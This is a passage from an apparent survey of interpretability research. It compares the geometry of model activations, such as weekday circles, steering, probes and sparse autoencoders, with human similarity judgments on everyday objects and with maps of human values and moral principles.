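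They then checked whether values that are far apart in the activations are also far apart in the outputs, measuring distance in the activations both along the curve and in a straight line. In all four tasks, distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve more closely than straight-line distances did.

| Concept | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering in a straight line |
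|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The last two columns come from steering experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve, which represents the model's normal behaviour. Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single value. This would be expected if the straight path runs through the middle of the loop. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with straight steering as with steering along the curve.

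They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

In a further test, researchers assigned words to the points of a grid. The model saw only a long random walk through the grid, written as a list of words, but its activations came to form a curved sheet with the grid's layout. Distances between outputs correlated at 0.99 with distances along the sheet and at 0.90 with straight-line distances. Words can therefore take on a new geometry within a single prompt, which is another difficulty for the whole-space claim.

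The low correlations for straight-line distances are weaker evidence against linear maps than they seem. On a regular heptagon with radius 1, the straight-line distances from Monday are 0.87 to Tuesday, 1.56 to Wednesday and 1.95 to Thursday, which correlate at 0.99 with the number of days in between. A plain circle would therefore hardly lower the correlation, so the actual loops must be stretched or bent in other ways. A linear map can undo stretching but not bending. Wurgaft and colleagues used raw distances and did not look for the best-fitting linear map, so their results don't show how well it would do. They also compared the model only with itself and did not ask people how similar they find the months or ages.

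### A ring or seven points

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether the weekday curve is real. Researchers observe seven clusters and draw a curve through them, but the stretches between the clusters might not correspond to anything. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, another language model, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented time continuously.

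Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but found it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the ring.

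Sentences that were uncertain between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the ring either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. As the sentence became less definite, the activation moved inwards rather than around the ring towards the other day. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

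The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues reported may be partly due to their choice of a layer close to the output, where a small change in the activation translates fairly directly into a small change in the probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then changed rapidly between days. Seven discrete states would explain this pattern, but a week has only seven days, so a continuous concept such as colour could behave differently. Part of the pattern also comes from each day having its own word.

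A linear explanation can handle seven points, one for each day of the week, more easily than a ring, because the map only has to put each day in the right place. But an analyst should not read a position between two days as a mixture of them.

Few of these studies concern concepts that matter for safety. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not tested refusal or sycophancy. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, did study concepts such as power-seeking and corrigibility, in two small language models. They trained networks to compress the activations for each concept, then compared the straight-line distance between compressed points with the length of the shortest path that takes account of how the activations vary. They argue that the ratio of path length to straight-line distance should be close to 1 in a flat space. It was often much higher, and it differed between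 concepts.

This measure does not isolate curvature. If decompression doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 even though nothing was curved. The steering results are more convincing. For many of the traits tested, moving activations along curved paths changed the models' behaviour more effectively than a straight vector did. The curved method includes a form of straight steering as a special case, so it should do at least as well if properly tuned. Its success suggests that straight steering is not the best option for these traits, but it does not establish what shape they have.

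### Whether a circle is linear after all

One defence of linear explanations is that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their circles nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension is not enough. A linear map with two rows can carry the whole circle into human concept space. It may stretch the circle into an oval, but the days of the week stay in the same order around it. If people also think of the week as a cycle, the relation claim could hold here even though no single direction represents "day of the week".

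There is some reason to expect such a match. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to a pattern in the texts that models learn from. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this regularity produces circles in word embeddings. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months, because other words also vary with the time of year. People wrote the texts, so the circle indirectly reflects how they talk about the calendar, but it is not a measurement of their concepts.

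The defence fails where people arrange the concepts in a different shape. Someone may think of the week as a line that starts on Monday and ends on Sunday. If the days form a regular heptagon in the model, the days with the highest and lowest projections are three days apart in every direction. Monday and Sunday are adjacent on the heptagon, so no linear map can put them at opposite ends of a line.

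Distances around the circle also need a nonlinear step. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) argues that the cosine between two activations may encode the shortest path between them along the manifold. On the heptagon, the cosines between Monday and the next three days are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which correspond to angles of 51, 103 and 154 degrees, in the correct ratio of 1 to 2 to 3. An analyst could therefore read two coordinates linearly and then calculate the distances, provided that the feature is a circle around a known centre.

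Lying in a linear subspace is also a weak condition. Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional flat space, so the defence is informative only when the subspace has far fewer dimensions than there are values, such as two dimensions for twelve months. It does not help with the onion-like networks, because their layers share the same subspace.

Yao and colleagues are among several researchers who have tried to restate the hypothesis more precisely. They propose that every claim specify what kind of object represents the feature, which may be a plane rather than a line, and which changes of coordinates leave the claim unaffected. By this standard, "no line separates Tuesday and Thursday from the other days" is a robust claim about the heptagon, because it stays true under every invertible linear map. "The days form a circle" is less robust, because such a map can turn the circle into an oval.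 The correlations that Wurgaft and colleagues report can also change, because they depend on lengths.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, keep the idea of one direction per feature and derive predictions from it. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large dictionary. They prove that if texts combine these features in enough ways, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes should therefore find the same common features. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found by autoencoders with about 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

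This is good evidence that many features are stable, but not that all features are atomic. The weekday circle is hard to fit into the theory. Treating each day as an atom would suit the seven separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found, but the theory requires that no small group of atoms can cancel out when added with positive or negative weights. Any three arrows in a plane can cancel out this way, so if a text can have two active features, the seven days can be atoms only if they also differ outside the plane of the circle.

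A sum of separate concepts also leaves out who does what, so "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that models combine each item with its role by multiplying the entries of one vector by those of another, and then add up the results. For simple sentences of this form, their formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the activations of three embedding models and over 60% in three language models. The formula also explains why linear probes and analogies work, since changing the subject from "actor" to "chef" adds the same vector regardless of the rest of the sentence.

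However, changing the object from "actor" to "chef" adds a different vector. A linear probe can still detect whether a chef appears anywhere in the sentence by adding up its scores for the separate roles. But an analyst who wants to steer the model has no single "chef" vector to add to the activations, because the right vector depends on whether the chef is seeing or being seen.

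## Fitting a linear map from model states to human judgments

Researchers can test linear explanations more directly by measuring human concepts without using the model, then checking how well a linear map from the model's activations predicts the human data. The largest tests of this kind use pictures of everyday objects. Linear maps predict the human data well in these tests, but a good fit is not always evidence of shared structure.

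### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone might pick the flamingo, which implies that the suit and the car are the most similar pair. People don't have to rate similarity with a number, so differences in how they use rating scales don't matter. The third object also provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

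Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people. Covering every possible set of three objects would take 1.06 billion judgments, so they fit a model to predict the missing ones.

The model is an embedding that gives each object a list of weights, one for each dimension, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the scalar product of their lists. The probability that people treat a and b as the most similar pair among a, b and c is

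p(a, b) = e^(a·b) / (e^(a·b) + e^(a·c) + e^(b·c))

Suppose there are three dimensions, for metal, household and animal. A knife is at (1, 0.5, 0), a table at (0, 1.5, 0), a candelabra at (1, 1, 0), and a cat and a dog are at (0, 0, 2). The scalar product of the cat and the dog is 4, and that of either animal with the candelabra is 0, so the model predicts that 96% of people will choose the candelabra as the odd one out. For the knife, the table and the candelabra, it predicts that 40% will choose the table, 40% the knife and 19% the candelabra.

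To estimate the weights, a computer starts with random values and adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible. A penalty pushes most weights to zero and removes dimensions that contribute little. For THINGS, this left 66 dimensions, which people can usually name by looking at the objects with the largest weights. Some dimensions concern appearance, such as "colourful", and others concern meaning, such as "animal-related".

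The similarity rule is not a pure distance, as a little algebra shows:

a·b = ½|a|² + ½|b|² − ½|a − b|²

The rule includes a term for each object as well as the distance between them. The vector form of Tversky's contrast model has such terms too, but here both objects always get the same weight, so the rule cannot produce asymmetry. The task couldn't reveal asymmetry anyway, because its pairs are unordered.

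The embedding assumes a vector space, and its predictions for new choices test that assumption. The predictions were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. No single set of predictions could reach 100%, because people disagree. Hebart and colleagues gave the same triplets to many people and estimated that the best possible score, the noise ceiling, is 67.7% or 68.7%, depending on the sample. The embedding's score is therefore nearly nine-tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. This is good evidence that the average person's similarity judgments about everyday objects approximately fit a vector space.

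The ceiling is much higher, at 86.3%, for predicting a person's choice from their own earlier answer to the same triplet. People saw the triplet again after only 16 to 20 others, so they may have remembered some answers. Still, much of the apparent noise probably comes from lasting differences between people, which no single map for everyone can capture.

### How well a linear map predicts the choices

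In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave image networks the same task. For each set of three pictures, they calculated the cosine between each pair of activations and took the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. They then fitted a linear map W, which replaces each activation x with Wx, to maximise the probability of the human choices. They tested W on triplets of objects not used in the fitting, so it could not succeed by memorising objects.

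With the map, the best networks agreed with people on 60% to 61.5% of choices. These results come from an earlier version of the data, with 1.46 million judgments, for which the ceiling was 67.2% and a human embedding reached about 64%. Larger networks did no better, and a network's accuracy at classifying photographs correlated only weakly with how well it matched people (0.10 before fitting W and 0.22 after). The kind of training mattered more, and the best networks had learned from captioned pictures or from a very large and varied set of photographs. However, increasing the captioned pictures from 400 million to 6.6 billion made little difference.

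The gap between these networks and the human embedding overstates the networks' flaws, because the embedding was fitted to human judgments about every object in its test, whereas W was tested on choices about objects that were not used to fit it.

The same map also improved agreement with two other datasets, in which groups of 20 people arranged 118 or 144 pictures on a screen. This is stronger evidence of common structure than the THINGS score alone, because the people, pictures and task were all different.

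Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, repeated the exercise with the larger dataset and several versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The results for one version show how much a linear map can add:

| Basis of the prediction | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
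| CLIP activations without a map | 47.5% |
| CLIP activations with a linear map | 60.5% |
| Human embedding with 66 dimensions | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling across people | 67.7% to 68.7% |
| Noise ceiling within one person | 86.3% |

Fitting a linear map raises the activations' performance from about two-fifths to almost four-fifths of the way between guessing and the ceiling across people. Raw distances between activations can therefore seriously underestimate how much human structure a linear map can recover.

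### Different maps that fit equally well

Different linear maps can predict the human judgments equally well. After the mapping, the similarity of x and y is (Wx)·(Wy). Rotating the output space changes W but leaves every scalar product, and so every prediction, the same. The odd-one-out choices alone are therefore not enough to identify which axis stands for "animal". The human embedding largely avoids this problem because its weights must be non-negative and mostly zero, and a rotation would usually break both conditions.

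An analyst can get named coordinates by fitting the human dimensions directly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for 45 dimensions, most networks predicted the most important ones with an R² above 0.7, but the fit was worse for less important ones. The food and animal dimensions were easy to recover, while those for sports equipment and royal objects were hard.

Maps can also differ by more than a rotation and still predict human choices about equally well. In the 2023 study, the researchers fitted one map to agree with people as closely as possible and another that also had to preserve which pictures were close together in the original activations. The first predicted 60.5% of human choices and the second 60.4%. The first map kept the same nearest neighbour for only 12% of photographs, compared with 76% for the second. Classifiers trained on five examples of each new category averaged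 71% accuracy with the original activations, but only 51% after the first map and 72% after the second.

THINGS triplets combine objects at random. A typical choice is between an animal, a food and a tool, which reveals a lot about broad categories and almost nothing about whether a corgi is more like a husky or a poodle. The agreement supports the relation claim at the level of broad categories. To test finer distinctions, an analyst would need judgments that compare objects of the same kind.

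### Human dimensions and model dimensions

Researchers can also estimate an embedding for the model and compare its dimensions with the human ones. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025). They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations of VGG-16, an older image classifier, for 24,102 pictures of THINGS objects. The resulting embedding had 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

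The similarities between objects in the two embeddings correlated at 0.55, and matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Even dimensions that looked alike differed in their details. For example, cages and mesh had high weights on the network's animal dimension, and some animals had low weights. Independent raters judged that most human dimensions concern meaning, whereas more of the network's dimensions concern appearance or a mixture of meaning and appearance. The raters found the same difference in four other networks.

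These comparisons match one dimension with one other. A fitted linear map could combine several of the network's dimensions, for example by subtracting a dimension for mesh from the one for animals. The correlation of 0.55 is therefore not an upper limit on what a linear explanation could achieve with this network.

Some of the evidence about language models comes from their answers rather than their activations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Changde Du and colleagues gave the THINGS task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old, and obtained 66-dimensional embeddings that closely matched the human one. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-VL, a newer model that takes pictures and text, on 453,642 triplets. The models agreed with people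 on 37% to 41% of choices when they answered immediately and 52% to 55% when they reasoned first. Training them on human choices with written explanations raised agreement to 56% to 57%, still well below the ceiling.

Such answers are a poor substitute for testing activations. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 40% to 52% just because it was prompted to reason first, so a low score does not show that the model lacks the relevant information. The linear map on CLIP also did better than all three trained versions, although the test sets differed.

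### Convex regions without human similarity

If human categories are convex, one might expect networks with more convex categories to agree better with people. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested this in 12 vision transformers, half of them fine-tuned to classify photographs. They measured the convexity of 27 broad THINGS categories with the graph score, which follows paths between nearest neighbours, and compared it with odd-one-out accuracy. The two correlated strongly in the first half of the layers. In late layers, the correlation was mostly positive for the networks without fine-tuning but strongly negative for the fine-tuned ones. With only six networks in each group, these correlations are imprecise.

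Changing the networks gives clearer evidence. Fine-tuning raised convexity in the last layer by an average of 27 percentage points, but raised agreement with people by only 0.6 points. In one network, BEiT large, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while agreement fell slightly, from 37.0% to 36.3%. Fitting a linear map to human choices in the networks without fine-tuning raised agreement by 13.7 points and convexity by 3.1 points.

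A network can have one property without the other because convexity concerns the shape of each region, while similarity depends on where the regions are. A network could have perfectly convex regions for cats, dogs and candelabras and still put the candelabras between the cats and the dogs. An invertible linear map preserves straight-line convexity, so the graph score could change here only because stretching the space changes which points are nearest neighbours.

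### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A map may predict every concept on an analyst's list and still mislead, because the model also uses a concept that is not on the list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues illustrate this in *Concept frustration* (2026) with someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. Without the concept of depth, they cannot make sense of a traveller who dives into the ocean and gets closer to both.

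They call this frustration and define it by whether similarities are positive or negative. Take two known concepts and a hidden feature of the model. If the known concepts are both similar to the hidden feature, or both opposed to it, they should be similar to each other. If only one is opposed to it, they should be opposed to each other. The three are frustrated when this rule fails. In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both occur with emotional intensity.

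A linear map is still possible under frustration. In a plane, the arrows for positive and negative sentiment can be 120 degrees apart, with the arrow for intensity halfway between them. The cosine is then −0.5 between positive and negative, and 0.5 between intensity and each of them, which is the frustrated pattern. The problem is that the analyst's list does not include intensity.

To detect frustration, Parisini and colleagues count directions in activation space according to how much they affect a classifier's answer. If g is the gradient of the classifier's score, as in TCAV, and p is the probability it assigns to "yes", the similarity of two directions q and d depends on

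average of p(1 − p)(q·g)(d·g)

over inputs about which the classifier is uncertain. Directions that make no difference to the answer then count for nothing. In 600 simulated datasets, this measure was higher when the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones, while ordinary angles did not reliably reveal the conflict. Frustration also reduced the accuracy of models that had to base their answers on the known concepts alone, although it did not make the task harder for an unrestricted model.

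The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained models to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and to tell gulls from terns in photographs. Adding the missing concept to the list reduced the frustration between the other two in both cases, but the reductions were barely significant (p = 0.049), and each result came from ten splits of a single dataset. The method can also miss concepts entirely, because it can find a missing one only if the classifier is nonlinear. If the classifier's score is a linear function of the activations, g is the same for every input, so the similarity between any two directions that affect the score is exactly 1 or −1 and the rule about signs always holds.

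### Why 500 examples can fit anything

VGG-16's second-to-last layer computes 4,096 activations for each picture. Suppose an analyst records these activations for 500 pictures and labels each picture "dangerous" or "safe". A linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly, whatever the labels are, if the activations are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as one picture's activations being a weighted sum of the others'.

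To see why, write the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the desired scores as a list y, with 1 for "dangerous" and −1 for "safe". The probe w must satisfy

Xw = y

This is a set of 500 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Because the rows are independent, it has a solution for every possible y. A probe therefore exists for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to label the pictures, including labels that the analyst assigns by tossing a coin. A probe can also reproduce any graded scores exactly, whether they are people's ratings of danger or the number of letters in each picture's file name.

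Adding examples only slowly limits which labellings a linear probe can fit. If its cutoff is also fitted, the probe can separate every labelling of up to 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194. With one picture for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, a linear map from this layer could match any human coordinates, real or invented, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the layer encodes human judgments.

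Testing the probe on new data removes most of this problem, since a probe trained on coin-toss labels will be right only half the time on new pictures. But if the new pictures show the same objects, a probe may succeed by recognising the objects. To check for this, an analyst can give each object a random label, use it for all pictures of that object, and train a second probe on these control labels. If the probe for "dangerous" scores 90% and the control probe scores 85%, most of the first result probably comes from recognising objects. Testing on new objects, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

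In another control in the 2023 study, the researchers fitted a map to false choices, in which the odd one out was never the object people had picked. This either left the activations unchanged or made them much worse for other tasks. The improvement from the real map therefore seems to depend on what people actually chose, not just on the extra fitting.

A probe that works on new objects may still be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, or information that the model never uses. Interventions can address both problems. Mahner and colleagues tested what the network's dimensions detect by changing the colour, shape and background of pictures, and found that the dimensions mostly responded as their names suggested. To test whether the model uses a dimension, an analyst has to change the activations themselves and observe the output, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello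 network.

The human data must also come from people rather than from a model's estimates. Moullec and Douven (2024), in *Cheaper Spaces*, propose using existing word embeddings to approximate similarity judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses CLIP to estimate the 66 human dimensions for THINGS pictures that nobody had judged. Both shortcuts are reasonable for their purposes, but fitting a map from CLIP to the estimated dimensions would partly test CLIP against itself.

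### The cost of a more flexible map

A nonlinear map can find concepts that a linear one misses, such as "black" in the Othello network. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not try nonlinear maps, and they acknowledge that simple ones might match human choices better.

A flexible map can match human judgments by doing computation that the model has not done. The raw pixels contain all the information that any layer has about a picture, so a map of unlimited power would do at least as well on them as on the last layer. Its success at detecting a zebra would show that the picture contains one, but not that the network represents zebras. Alain and Bengio's comparison of layers was informative because linear probes can compute so little on their own.

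A more flexible map doesn't necessarily fit new data well either. In *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019) argued that linear maps miss nonlinear relations between words and concepts, and trained a three-layer network to assign word vectors to 637 concepts. On new words, its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was only 0.22. It scored 0.81 on "province" and 0 on "location". The paper compares the network with cosine similarity but not with a trained linear map, so we can't tell whether nonlinearity helped. A fair comparison would train linear and nonlinear maps on the same examples, test both on new ones, and check how much each gains on control labels.

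### Three reasons for a poor fit

When a linear map fails on new data, the model may lack the concept, it may encode the concept nonlinearly, or the human judgments may have no stable structure to fit. The failure alone can't distinguish these cases, but other measurements can.

| Reason for the poor fit | Do repeated human judgments agree? | Does a small nonlinear map succeed on new data? |
|---|---|---|
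| The model lacks the concept | Yes | No, at any layer |
| The model encodes it nonlinearly | Yes | Yes, and it does much better than on control labels |
| The human data have no stable structure | No | No |

It makes sense to check the human data first, because no map can predict judgments that aren't repeatable. The reliability of average ratings is the correlation expected between them and the averages from another group of the same size. Even a perfect map's predictions should correlate with the ratings at no more than about the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.36 limits the correlation to about 0.6. For choices, the corresponding limit is the noise ceiling.

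Researchers can also look for structure that appears in independent sets of judgments. *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts* describes an odd-one-out experiment in which 1,104 people judged 50 abstract nouns. The researchers built two separate similarity tables and searched for groups of words that appeared in both. Even stable judgments may depend on the question asked. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged the same 190 THINGS objects by appearance, by function or by where one would find them. A map fitted to one of these sets could fail on another even if each set is perfectly reliable.

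If the human data are stable, comparing several models helps to explain why a linear map predicts some judgments poorly. Networks trained on captioned pictures predicted choices about sports equipment much better than those trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both kinds of network were tested against the same human judgments, so the judgments can't explain the ImageNet networks' poor predictions. These networks either lack the concept or encode it in a form that a linear map can't recover, and only nonlinear maps could distinguish between these explanations.

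Some concepts may be missing from a model because of its training data. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people with language models on about 4,442 words. The models recovered features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not sensory and motor features. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that language models' representations diverged from human judgments on visual dimensions of THINGS objects. The natural explanation is that the models lack information people get by seeing and touching things. Still, failing to find a concept doesn't prove it is absent, because it might have been found with a different map or in a different layer.

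A poor fit can also result from having too few examples. In the 2023 study, the map for the larger CLIP networks was a 768-by-768 matrix, with 589,824 entries, and the researchers had only 1,854 objects to fit and test it. This shortage could explain part of the remaining gap between CLIP and the human embedding. One could test this by fitting the map to increasing numbers of objects and checking whether its accuracy on new objects is still rising.

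## The structure of human value concepts

Linear maps predict human judgments best for pictures of ordinary objects. Concepts such as fairness, loyalty and freedom cannot be photographed, and people disagree about what they involve. Igor Douven and other supporters of conceptual spaces have warned that the approach, which works well for perceptual concepts, does not obviously extend to abstract ones. Psychologists and philosophers have nevertheless drawn maps of values, though these maps differ considerably in what they represent.

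### Schwartz's circle

The best-known map of human values is a circle that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He divided values into ten basic types according to the goals they serve, and these types form four broader groups around the circle. The first group, self-transcendence, contains universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for people one knows). Next is conservation, which contains conformity and tradition, which share a segment, and then security. It is followed by self-enhancement (power and achievement) and openness to change (stimulation and self-direction), with hedonism between these two groups. Self-direction borders on universalism, which completes the circle.

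The circle comes from questionnaires in which people rate several dozen values, such as "social power" or "an exciting life", from −1 for values they oppose to 7 for values of supreme importance to them. Researchers correlate the ratings across people and use multidimensional scaling to place highly correlated values close together. If people who care about wealth also tend to care about authority, the two end up as neighbours. Schwartz's explanation is that the same actions often serve neighbouring values, while pursuing a value tends to get in the way of its opposite. For example, someone who seeks power over others often has to neglect their welfare.

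Two values are opposed when people who prioritise one tend to give the other lower priority. Some people rate almost everything as important, so even opposed values can correlate positively in the raw ratings, though less strongly than neighbouring values do. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating, so that someone who rates benevolence 7 and power 5 looks the same as someone who rates them 4 and 2. The subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because each person's ten scores now add up to zero. If all ten vary equally, the average correlation between two values must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if everyone answered at random. Some opposition is therefore expected, and the informative result is which values are opposed.

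This circular pattern is fairly stable across countries. Schwartz's first data came from 20 countries, and researchers have since used his questionnaires in more than 80. In 2008, Johnny Fontaine and colleagues compared students and teachers from 38 countries and found that the circle described the average structure very well. Chance differences between samples explained at least half of the departures from it. Some of the rest were systematic: the contrast between values of protection and values of growth was sharper in more developed countries. If that difference amounts to stretching the circle along one axis, a linear map can reproduce it.

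Like the circle of weekdays, Schwartz's circle fits in a plane but not on a single axis. The four groups can be placed at equal distances around a circle of radius 1:

| Group | Position from self-enhancement to self-transcendence | Position from conservation to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 1 | 0 |
| Openness to change | 0 | 1 |
| Self-enhancement | −1 | 0 |
| Conservation | 0 | −1 |

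The first axis gives openness and conservation the same score, although they are opposites. Turning the axis by 45 degrees separates them, but then openness and self-transcendence both score 0.71. Every line through the centre has this problem, because each score except the highest and lowest belongs to two points on the circle. An analyst who ranks people or models only from selfish to caring therefore can't distinguish a traditionalist from an adventurer, but could do so with a linear map that has two rows.

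Distances on Schwartz's circle show which priorities go together across a population, not how similar people think the values are. People who like skiing may also tend to like wine, but few of them would say that skiing resembles wine. Testing the relation claim for value concepts therefore requires judgments about the concepts themselves. Treating the circle as a vector space also has an odd consequence. If power is exactly opposite benevolence, their vectors add up to zero, so someone devoted to both values is placed at the same point as someone devoted to neither.

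Other researchers divide up values differently. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which compares how people and language models prioritise moral statements, labels each statement according to three theories. It puts the statement that people should not pollute the environment for short-term profit under universalism in Schwartz's theory, care and purity in Moral Foundations Theory, and the environment and future generations in a third scheme. All three classifications are reasonable, but an analyst would get a different set of axes from each theory.

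Moral Foundations Theory pairs a virtue with a vice for each of five moral concerns, such as care and fairness. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested whether language models represent the virtue and vice in each pair as opposite directions. The researchers centred each model's activations, then built a prototype for each virtue and vice by averaging the activations for its most typical actions. Only gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a variant of it had a negative cosine between virtue and vice for all five concerns. Their cosines ranged from −0.38 to −0.03, far from the −1 of exact opposites.

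The other models may still distinguish kindness from cruelty. Suppose the prototype for kindness is (1, 0.3) and that for cruelty is (1, −0.3), where the first coordinate represents their common topic, how people treat each other. Their cosine is 0.83, but a linear map that keeps only the second coordinate makes them exact opposites. The same work found a modest match between each action's closeness to its prototype and human typicality ratings. The results suggest that models may track how serious a wrong is better than how admirable a virtue is.

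### Moral principles as regions

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2017) proposed a map based on judgments about moral cases. Each case, such as whether Germany was right to phase out nuclear power, is a point, and the distance between two cases represents how different they are morally. A moral principle is a region around one or more paradigm cases, the clearest examples of where it applies. A new case falls under the principle with the nearest paradigm, as in Gärdenfors's account of categories. Peterson bases this on Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike.

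His book *The Ethics of Technology* applies the method to five principles. Roughly, they require that an option:

- produce at least as large a surplus of benefits over costs as any alternative (cost-benefit);
- take reasonable precautions against uncertain but serious threats (precaution);
- avoid significant long-term depletion of resources (sustainability);
- leave people's independence and freedom intact (autonomy);
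- avoid unfair inequalities (fairness).

In a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person may compare the risk of catastrophe and another fairness, so averaging their answers would combine judgments about different things. She also thought that Peterson's short case descriptions each favoured one principle. For example, the description of the greenhouse gas case covered sustainability but left out the unequal harm to poorer countries, so it is unsurprising that most people chose sustainability.

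In *Martin Peterson*, another review of the book, Lokhorst (2018) repeated the question about similarity and added that nothing in the geometry supports having five principles, since four or six paradigms would divide the space just as well. He asked why Peterson had not used a standard statistical method, such as factor analysis, to find out which principles matter.

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, answered with a larger experiment. They wrote or selected ten cases, two for each principle, and made sure that the two had little in common on the surface. One autonomy case concerned internet censorship in China and the other fracking in the United States. Engineering students rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases from 1 to 7 and chose a principle for each case. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had data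 from 392 students.

In a three-dimensional map of the average similarity ratings, the two cases for each principle lay close together. This happened whether students rated the cases before or after seeing the list of principles, so the list did not create the pattern. The map also fitted the ratings better than such maps usually fit random numbers, though it only narrowly passed the researchers' strictest test.

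The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99, but this is not a decisive answer to Shrader-Frechette, because an average over many people can be reliable even when they disagree a great deal. Any two students' ratings correlated on average at only 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other. By the formula for group averages, a correlation of 0.29 between individuals gives a reliability of 0.99 for 173 people, the number who completed that version. Only 9% of the students assigned all ten cases to the intended principles.

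A second analysis provides a better answer to her objection. Verheyen and Peterson gave each student separate weights on a common set of axes. No student had weights close to zero, so everyone's judgments were related to the common map. Students who chose unintended principles tended to fit it less well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. Different people may therefore attend to different respects, as Shrader-Frechette suspected, but many of these differences could be different weights on the same few dimensions.

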